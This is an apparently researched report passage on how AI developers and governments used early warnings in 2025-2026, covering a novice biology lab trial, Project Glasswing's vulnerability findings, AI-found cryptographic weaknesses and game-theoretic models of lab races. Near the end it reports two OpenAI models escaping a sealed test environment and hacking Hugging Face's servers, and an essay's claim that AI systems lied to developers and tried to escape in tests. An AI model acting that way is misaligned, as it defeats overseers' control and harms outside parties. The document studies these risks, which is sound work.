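These measures protect only models a company runs on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it, which makes built-in refusals much easier to remove. In August 2025, weeks after it first applied the High safeguards, OpenAI released two open-weight models. Both scored above the human average of 40 percent on a separate set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, though below o3. By May 2026, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) described one open-source model as roughly level with human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and others as equal to that model or better.

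The median expert estimated 0.4 percent on the assumption that governments would require the most advanced models to stay private, so the figure does not apply today. Teran notes in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* that the leading developers' biological safeguards are voluntary and that no universal standard specifies what they should include. If an attacker can switch to an open model of similar ability, a warning that leads two companies to add filters reduces the risk much less than the survey suggests.

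### Beginners in the laboratory

Test scores do not show whether a beginner can put an AI model's advice into practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial run by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave 76 of them internet access without AI and 77 internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

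The AI group could use o3, which had matched the top virologists, and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had just placed under ASL-3. Both models ran without the filters that normally block help with dangerous biology.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks used a harmless virus to represent the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles.

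Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so the difference is not evidence that AI made people perform worse.

The results suggest that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one. Combining all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

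Participants' records suggest why the help was limited. The models explained routine procedures well, but for the DNA task they often suggested the wrong sequences or materials, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. Some skills are also easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and the AI group came to see it as less useful as the weeks went on.

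The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

The study's conditions also differed from those of a real attack. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier. But they could not study at home, and they had only four hours of training in using AI. A determined person with more time might get more out of the same models, and so might a trained biologist, who can recognise bad answers and ask better questions.

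Evidence from planning exercises is more worrying. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with an unfiltered version of Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. The company also ran a laboratory trial with eight people in 2024 and found no benefit from AI, but all eight did surprisingly well at the basic tasks, so there was little room for AI to help.

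### What forecasters expected from the trial

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their answers.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
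| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they greatly overestimated what beginners could do in eight weeks. They were more realistic about how much AI would help. Their median forecasts imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, close to the trial's combined estimate of 1.4 for a typical task, while the superforecasters' figures imply that AI would double the chance of success. The groups were small, so the differences between them could partly reflect chance.

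AI did well on a virology test sooner than forecasters in the earlier survey had expected. Here they overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. Together, these errors suggest that a high test score is a weaker sign of practical danger than people had assumed.

The same 77 people also estimated the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, this time defined as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference. After learning the trial's results, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent.

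By the time of this survey, o3 had matched the top virologists. If the earlier experts' conditional forecast still held, the median forecast should have been near 1.5 percent even before the trial's results were known. It was 0.3 percent, the same as the earlier baseline. The two surveys had different mixes of respondents, and some respondents may not have known about o3's result. An ability can also seem more alarming as a hypothetical than once it exists and nothing terrible has happened. This is a good reason not to treat 1.5 percent as the current risk.

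A stronger laboratory result would raise respondents' estimates of the outbreak risk. If a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median estimate would be 0.7 percent. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3 percent, almost the same as the earlier experts' 1.25 percent for AI that enables half of non-experts to make influenza. The two groups therefore agree fairly well on how dangerous practical help would be, but disagree about how much a test score reveals about it.

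### False alarm or early warning?

Waiting to see whether an epidemic occurs will not settle whether the warnings of February 2025 were right. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 86 percent if the yearly risk were 1.5 percent, and 97 percent if it were 0.3 percent. A decade without one would therefore be only slight evidence that the higher figure was wrong.

Mid-2025 models probably could not give beginners the help with laboratory work that the companies feared, so in that respect the alarm came too early. Anthropic's trials suggest that its concern about attack planning was justified. The effect on people with some laboratory training is still uncertain, and they may be the most likely to turn better advice into a working pathogen.

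On the evidence so far, the warning was early for the models that prompted it, but it could still prove right for newer ones. OpenAI continued to apply its High safeguards in 2026, including to its biology model, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* placed another model among the best on the virology test. But leading models had already outscored the experts in 2025, so higher scores are little help in judging whether beginners can now succeed in a laboratory. Forecasters who had seen the trial's results expected only 7 percent of people with AI to succeed if it were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

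Even so, adding the safeguards was reasonable. Like the officials in Honolulu, the companies had to decide before they could know how serious the danger was. At $10 million per life, lowering the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion a year. The companies could also reverse their decision later. The case would be weaker if the filters were blocking a lot of valuable research, so the lack of figures on this matters.

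A better test of the danger would probably take longer and so give less notice. The laboratory trial began in late June 2025, and its results appeared nearly eight months later, in February 2026. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would have doubled more than twice in that period. If Anthropic had started such a trial when it issued its warning in February 2025, and the results had taken as long, they would have arrived about five months after it released Claude Opus 4.

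## AI, hacking and cryptography: how notice was used in 2026

In biology, AI developers used their notice to withhold help from possible attackers. In computer security, defenders can also use it to fix the weaknesses an attack would exploit. Twice in 2026, developers found that their unreleased models could endanger widely used systems, and told some defenders first. Anthropic's published dates and counts for the April warning give some idea of how much repair work people can do in a few weeks.

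### Nine weeks of Project Glasswing

To break into a system through its software, an attacker has to find a flaw in the code and then write an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed. A patch closes the flaw, but only for users who install it.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws better than "all but the most skilled humans". The company had not trained it for security work. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

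Anthropic did not release the model. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could secure their own software. It called this Project Glasswing.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 partners get access | 0 |
| 22 May | Anthropic reports over 10,000 serious flaws found | 45 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the project to about 150 more organisations | 56 |
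| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use | 63 |

The first partners therefore had nine weeks' notice. The organisations that joined in June, many of them in power, water and healthcare, had a week at most, because each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 seven days later, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The nine weeks ended when the public got this guarded version, so attackers may have had to wait longer for the full ability. The US government later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. This would have given defenders some extra time.

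Nine weeks is short by the industry's standards. By convention, someone who finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, so that the software's makers can write a patch and users can install it. For a flaw reported on the day Glasswing began, the 90 days would have ended on 6 July, almost four weeks after the general release.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, says that most partners had each found hundreds of flaws of high or critical severity within a month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

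It did give figures for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself.

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
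| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14 percent of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and about 1 percent of the suspected serious flaws the model had flagged. Anthropic had sent some of the 530 reports unchecked, at the maintainers' request. At the launch in April, 99 percent of the flaws found were still unpatched. Six weeks later, the share for serious open-source flaws was about the same, because the model kept flagging more.

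The main limit was human labour. For each flaw, someone had to reproduce the problem, judge its severity, check whether a fix already existed and write a detailed report. The maintainers then had to design a patch, which took two weeks on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws they had already fixed, so the true figure is probably higher. Many maintainers were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

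Anthropic projected that its existing list would yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Even if maintainers had made all 75 fixes after 7 April, they would have needed more than six years to fix them all at that pace. The company expected the pace to rise as the 90-day deadlines approached, and it thought its count missed some patches because maintainers do not always announce them. But it acknowledged that the model was adding work to an already overloaded system.

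Organisations that repaired their own code moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Businesses using a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, although Anthropic did not say how many were serious. These organisations had paid staff and did not need to persuade a stranger that a flaw was real.

The term s(T) in the formula for a warning's value was therefore still rising when the notice ended. An open-source maintainer with a queue of unrepaired flaws would have benefited from another six months, unlike a family already in its basement. More people to check and patch flaws might have helped even more.

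### How large was the jump?

The warning was worth less if older models could already do the same things. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence and reaches a different conclusion about exploiting flaws than about finding them.

Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index to measure exploitation. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several of the older benchmarks.

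A defender who planned around the trend would have expected this ability in about November 2026. It arrived in April, so the defender had already lost seven months of preparation time before anyone announced it.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Published serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

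Results from curl, a data-transfer program that security researchers have examined unusually thoroughly, support this explanation. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that weren't real, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. The startup AISLE also says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. That is weaker evidence, since recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

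Mozilla, by contrast, found 271 flaws, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. It may have searched harder the second time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it made fewer mistaken reports and judged severity better. Both save human labour, which is the scarcest resource.

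### The cryptography warning

Cryptography keeps messages private and lets a computer check that a website is genuine. Programmers can often patch faulty code in weeks, but a weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic method affects every product that uses the method, and replacing it everywhere can take years.

Governments and companies had already started replacing older cryptographic methods because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published "post-quantum" standards for the replacements, which are based on different mathematics.

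The first public sign that AI might also threaten cryptography came on 28 July 2026, in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Researchers using Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in a proposed post-quantum signature scheme and in a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. The results were only a precursor to danger, since neither affected any system in use. In a comment republished by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to acquire this skill, because the move to new cryptographic methods was under way.

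The more serious findings became public on 5 December, in a joint statement by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI. The companies said that "in recent months" each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They stressed that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

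The two companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partners through classified channels and confirmed that it was new and valid. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had also received a briefing.

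On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. Eight large technology companies supported faster migration the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

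Neither the companies nor the agencies named the affected algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot calculate how much notice the government had before everyone else.

So much can be withheld because most defenders do not need the details. Software maintainers need to know where a flaw is to fix it, but an organisation can adopt the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Publishing the details would also help attackers, a problem hurricane forecasters do not have.

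Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish earlier. This is the clearest evidence that the findings changed anyone's plans, and it comes from the organisations that know most about those findings. The end of June 2027 was still almost seven months away, and AI time horizons would grow nearly fourfold by then if they kept doubling every 3.6 months. The switch also cannot protect messages already intercepted and stored.

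### The $200 billion reaction

On the evening of 2 December, Prince wrote that organisations should "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Those two methods secure web traffic and online banking, and bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to authorise payments. Bitcoin fell 14 percent, from about $59,300 shortly after his posts to nearly $50,900 the next morning (Torpey, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*). Cryptocurrencies together lost about $200 billion within 24 hours.

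C, the cost of acting on the warning, was probably far lower than the $200 billion, because Bitcoin was already falling for several reasons. Mawson (2026), in *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption*, quotes analysts who also blamed a $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance in October, uncertainty about US regulation and expectations of tighter interest-rate policy.

A fall in bitcoin's price also differs from the destruction of a house. If the price recovers, whoever bought at $50,900 gains what the seller lost. If the cryptography behind bitcoin is weaker than people thought, the coins were overpriced all along, and the price would have fallen whenever the news came out.

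The warning itself caused only the losses that came from confusion. Even 1 percent of $200 billion would be $2 billion, about 17 times the assumed cost of evacuating Honolulu.

Two days before the agencies' announcement, Anthropic had published unrelated research on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, and many people confused the two sets of findings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes the speculation that followed, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, reports that Prince suggested in a post he later deleted that the findings were worse than breaking RSA-2048, a common form of encryption.

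As in Honolulu, the warning was defensible but the instructions were too vague. The agencies said on the first day that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but they did not tell ordinary businesses which systems to replace first. The companies waited three more days to explain that their discoveries were unrelated to the post-quantum research. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the security researcher Christopher Soghoian argues that panic is an expensive way to carry out a major computer upgrade, and that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk. The agencies could have said more about priorities without revealing how the attacks work, although naming the affected algorithms would have told attackers where to look.

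### What ends the notice

A developer can decide who uses its model, but not how soon someone else builds an equivalent. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. On 27 August, it joined OpenAI and more than 100 other companies in warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

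Five days later, less than five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would limit the strongest abilities to trusted testers at first. Anthropic's forecast could still prove right, because the two companies measure danger differently and one rival is not "many". But defenders need to plan for the first rival to release such a model without adequate safeguards, rather than for the typical rival.

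The lead may have been even shorter in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within the same few months, so a third developer with a similar model could probably find them too.

The economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) sets out the general problem in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a framework for the research organisation RAND. The framework assumes that each possible user compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated the capability, that cost tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More people then find it worth acquiring, including some whom the authorities want to stop. Stopping them takes increasing effort, which may eventually exceed what the authorities can sustain, so controls can weaken even if the policy stays the same.

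A simple calculation shows how much time a control can buy. Suppose that reproducing a capability costs K today, that the cost halves every H months, and that a criminal group would pay at most v. The group can afford it after

**H × log₂(K / v) months**

If K is $200 million, v is $25 million and the cost halves every six months, the group has to wait for three halvings, or 18 months. An export control that doubles the cost adds one more halving, or six months. If the cost halves every three months instead, the wait is nine months without the control, and the control adds three.

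Sytsma concludes that export controls and limits on cloud computing give governments a limited amount of time, which they should use to build defences at later stages between model and harm. They can extend that time by choosing enforcement methods whose cost rises little as the number of people to watch increases. He does not treat the failure of containment as inevitable, because it requires three conditions to hold at once and policy can influence two of them.

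Falling training costs also help explain why there is any notice. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that cheaper training lets more developers reach a given level of performance and lets each developer reach a higher level than before. The developers with the most money should therefore usually encounter a new dangerous capability first.

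Copying can shorten their lead. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) quotes an April 2026 White House memorandum that accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". A model that only 50 vetted organisations can use should be harder to copy this way than a public one, so restricting access can delay rivals as well as criminals.

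The notice ends most completely when someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, because nobody can then limit who uses it. In late 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by some months. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) mentions in passing, without measuring it, that an open model might need "a few quarters" to roughly catch up.

If "a few quarters" means six to nine months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would be expected between October 2026 and January 2027. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. If open-weight developers stay six to nine months behind the trend, they will match Mythos Preview 13 to 16 months after its release, between May and August 2027. Epoch AI's interval for the seven-month lead is 3 to 13 months, which widens the range to between January 2027 and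 February 2028.

### The warning and the restriction

Project Glasswing combined a public warning, a better tool for selected defenders and a refusal to give the tool to anyone else. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access".

If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April with the same public warning, far more defenders could have used it, but attackers could have started writing exploits immediately, while repairs were taking weeks. That would have been dangerous, because the model's clearest advance was in exploiting flaws. If Anthropic had instead kept the model to itself and said nothing, it would have delayed attacks, but most of the flaws would still have been there when a rival caught up. Restricting access provided the time, T, and the warning and the model determined how much of the loss people averted in that time, s(T).

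Much of the searching could probably have happened without special access. May's count of published serious flaws was 3.6 times the 2025 level, so at the old rate organisations would have found about 28 percent of them. The warning, the money and the model together account for the other 72 percent. The curl result and the businesses that patched flaws with a public model suggest that the warning and the money account for a large share of that 72 percent. Mozilla's experience suggests that the model mattered too.

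The restriction was probably the main reason attackers did not get the new skill in exploitation during those nine weeks. It is uncertain how much harm this prevented. GPT-5.5 was close to the early version of Mythos Preview, and its launch led to no catastrophe, although attackers may need more than a few weeks to make full use of a new model. The drawback of the restriction was that few organisations had access. Anthropic itself thinks hundreds of thousands will probably need the most advanced tools, but it had invited only about 200 by June.

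In cryptography, secrecy mattered more. Defenders had known for years that they should switch, and in June, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to hurry. The December warning gave defenders a reason to move faster, and restricting the findings kept attackers from using them in the meantime.

Soghoian, citing a Reuters report, says the NSA has gone further by halting AI cryptography research at the companies and proposing rules for future work. A halt lowers the risk of a leak. But if foreign developers continue, American ones may no longer find the next weakness first, in which case they could not give advance notice of it. Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar argument, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

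The benefit to the two companies of switching early depends on when someone else finds the weaknesses and can exploit them. If that happens in early 2027, only the critical systems they have already moved will be safe. If it happens in 2028, before the original completion date, the faster switch could prevent most of the loss. If it happens after that date, switching early will not have prevented any loss.

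## Why warnings about AI may not be acted on

Anthropic and OpenAI acted on the biology, hacking and cryptography warnings, but mostly in ways that did little to hurt their competitive position. They added filters, held back a model for nine weeks and brought forward an upgrade. Acting on a warning that called for a long halt in development would hurt a developer far more, because it may lose its lead if it halts alone. The chance that people act on a warning (a in the formula) could therefore be low even when the evidence is good. Britain used little of its notice in early 2020, even though it had no competitor to fear.

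### Two labs in a race

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, uses game theory to analyse how two competing AI labs respond to early warnings. Each lab has a private early warning system, so it may hold evidence of an imminent risk that its rival cannot see. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other.

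The paper finds that fear of losing their position in the race can lead the labs to set too high a threshold of risk for taking action. Even compelling warnings then fail to bring about joint action. The paper calls this a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that the outcome depends on starting conditions as well as present ones.

A race can produce such a trap, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the safety project costs a lab $1 billion and would prevent an accident there that would cost the lab $10 billion and society as a whole $100 billion. If only one lab runs the project, it also loses $4 billion of business, $1 billion of it to its rival and the rest to other companies.

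| Who decides | Cost of acting | Loss prevented | Acts when the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts society's losses | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1% |
| A lab with no rival | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| A lab whose rival is also running the project | $2 billion | $10 billion | 20% |
| A lab whose rival is racing ahead | $5 billion | $10 billion | 50% |

If the evidence puts the risk at 30 percent, two labs that are already racing will keep racing, because neither will act alone when the risk is below 50 percent. Both would be better off acting together, which costs each lab $1 billion, compared with an average of $3 billion each if they race. A better test would not end the race unless it raised their estimate above 50 percent. A promise to act together would end it even at 30 percent, provided each lab believed the other would keep it.

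### Why a true warning can look like a trick

A lab gains ground if its warning persuades a rival to slow down, so the rival has reason to suspect that the warning is exaggerated. The ICML paper finds that a lab can undermine trust in the evidence the labs share by disclosing evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a danger is real. A test for it raises an alarm 80 percent of the time if the danger is real and 10 percent of the time if it is not. If the lab ran the test once and reports an alarm, the rival should raise its estimate to about 30 percent. But if the lab ran ten independent tests and reported only one that raised an alarm, the rival should raise its estimate only to about 7 percent, because ten tests would produce at least one alarm 65 percent of the time even if there were no danger. The rival will be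 just as skeptical of an honest lab that ran a single test, unless the lab can prove that it ran no others.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves. They are then more likely to catch an exaggeration, so a lab has less reason to exaggerate. For example, if tricking a rival into stopping is worth $1 billion to a lab, and getting caught would cost it $5 billion, the trick pays only when the chance of getting caught is below one in six. A lab far behind the leader has little chance of checking the leader's claims, so it has the most reason to doubt them.

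The cryptography warning of December 2026 fits this account. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses, British officials confirmed the discovery, and both companies then changed their own plans.

Outsiders had much less information in July. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), two of OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment during an internal evaluation and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. A commentary in Lawfare argued that OpenAI's "apology doubles as an advertisement" because it presented the models as too capable to contain. Hugging Face had reported the break-in before OpenAI said anything, so OpenAI did not invent the danger to impress people, although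 the suspicion is understandable.

Rival labs can check one another to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic published joint safety research in August 2025, and an OpenAI co-founder called for labs to test each other's models, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. One obstacle is antitrust law. Felstead (2026) writes that labs want to cooperate to prevent a catastrophe but fear liability under it, and argues that policymakers already have the tools to fix this.

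Seeing what a rival is doing can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper summarised in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), models two firms that can each stop developing a technology that may end in disaster. Firms with little trust in each other race until the disaster happens, while rational firms with a lot of trust almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news of a rival's decisions can make things worse at first, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping becomes self-enforcing only when the news travels fast enough. To act on a warning, a lab therefore needs to know that the danger is real and that its rival will respond to it.

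### A clearing house for reports

The government coordinator that IAPS proposes would address part of this problem. Both developers and independent researchers could report to it, and the "defender" agencies would form working groups with a designated lead, so that each warning reached someone responsible for acting on it. Developers would keep response plans ready, and everyone would use the same terms to judge how urgent a report is. An official could also compare reports from several labs, which would make exaggeration harder.

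Most of the evidence for the coordinator comes from failures it might have prevented. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 16th, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the case shows the need for better information-sharing requirements. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, but President Trump rescinded it in 2025 (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). IAPS wants Congress to create the coordinator by law, which would be harder to undo than an executive order.

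A clearing house would have a precedent in computer security. An early internet worm that spread far more widely than intended led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi*. This shows that a government can build such a body, though it did so only after the accident. A clearing house also cannot make a developer stop, so it would help most with threats that agencies can defend against themselves, such as flaws in power grid software.

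### Indications and warning

In a method called indications and warning, intelligence analysts list the signs they would expect before an attack, then watch for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies this method to the danger of people losing the ability to constrain an AI system. Its seven indicators include deception, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. Its scale runs from Level 0, with no signs, through Level 1, with signs only in research or controlled tests, to Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work.

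The scale is meant to stop people from dismissing each small incident in isolation. In two exercises that simulated a loss of control, the Institute found that people understood the consequences very differently. This supports the case for a shared vocabulary but does not show that the scale can predict anything.

The July incident would have been hard to place on the scale. The models were in an internal evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but they harmed an outside company, and measurable harm is one sign of Level 4. Officials who disagreed about the level would presumably disagree about the response too. The Institute left specific responses for later publications.

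A simulation by the AI research group EleutherAI gives some idea of how informative warning signs could be. It divides the AI work that goes into building new AI into work that supports human oversight and work that undermines it, and tracks their shares over time. Observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, so the signs are useful, but every safe path has an unsafe one that looks almost the same. In a typical failure, the share of work that undermines oversight passes 20 percent about 1.4 years after AI has doubled the speed of AI development. In the fastest failures, this takes about five months. The researchers say their numbers are very uncertain, but if a committee took several months to agree on a warning level, most of the shorter period would be gone.

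### Promises made in advance

If labs promise in advance to halt at a stated test result, they don't have to decide whether to halt while a rival is catching up. In the example above, if both labs made credible promises, each would act at a risk of 20 percent instead of 50 percent.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system for monitoring risks that build up across several developers at once, with "pre-committed off-ramps" to use before the trouble spreads. An article in War on the Rocks describes a version for rival countries. Labs and operators of large computing clusters would keep records that reveal tampering, a joint secretariat would check them, and the countries would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. The article concedes that verification cannot give countries an interest in restraint if they have none.

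Developers have a mixed record of keeping their promises. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI kept promises to add safeguards against biological misuse, without waiting for proof that their models were dangerous.

Promises to stop have done worse. Anthropic has dropped its binding commitment to pause training if capabilities outran its safety controls and adopted a nonbinding framework, according to FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*. This is a second-hand summary, and it attributes the change to competition without showing how the company reached the decision. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level AI first (*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). But OpenAI can decide for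 itself whether a project meets that description, and in late 2026 it was still competing with all its rivals.

These are only a few cases, but they fit the ICML model. The companies kept the promises that used up computing power and annoyed some users, and Anthropic dropped one that could have made it fall behind its competitors. A promise does little to reassure a rival if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep.

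### Would an accident bring action?

Some people expect governments to act once AI has visibly done harm. Legislators find it hard to justify restrictions against a danger nobody has seen, and an accident makes the danger visible. For example, the first Computer Emergency Response Team was set up in response to the Morris worm of 1988. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May and June 2026, some respondents expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could cause a global catastrophe.

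*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt to advanced AI development, argues that warnings may not be acted on. AI systems have already lied to their developers and tried to escape in tests, it says, with little reaction from the world. Because these behaviors first appeared in weak and contrived forms, each later and more competent attempt seems like old news. The harm may also not grow in step with the danger, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not do a tenth of the damage.

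The same essay argues that people could draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, companies might say they had to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one. It also points to Covid-19, after which the riskiest research on viruses continued largely unrestricted. Scientists still dispute whether a laboratory leak caused the pandemic, but one might have expected even the possibility to end that research.

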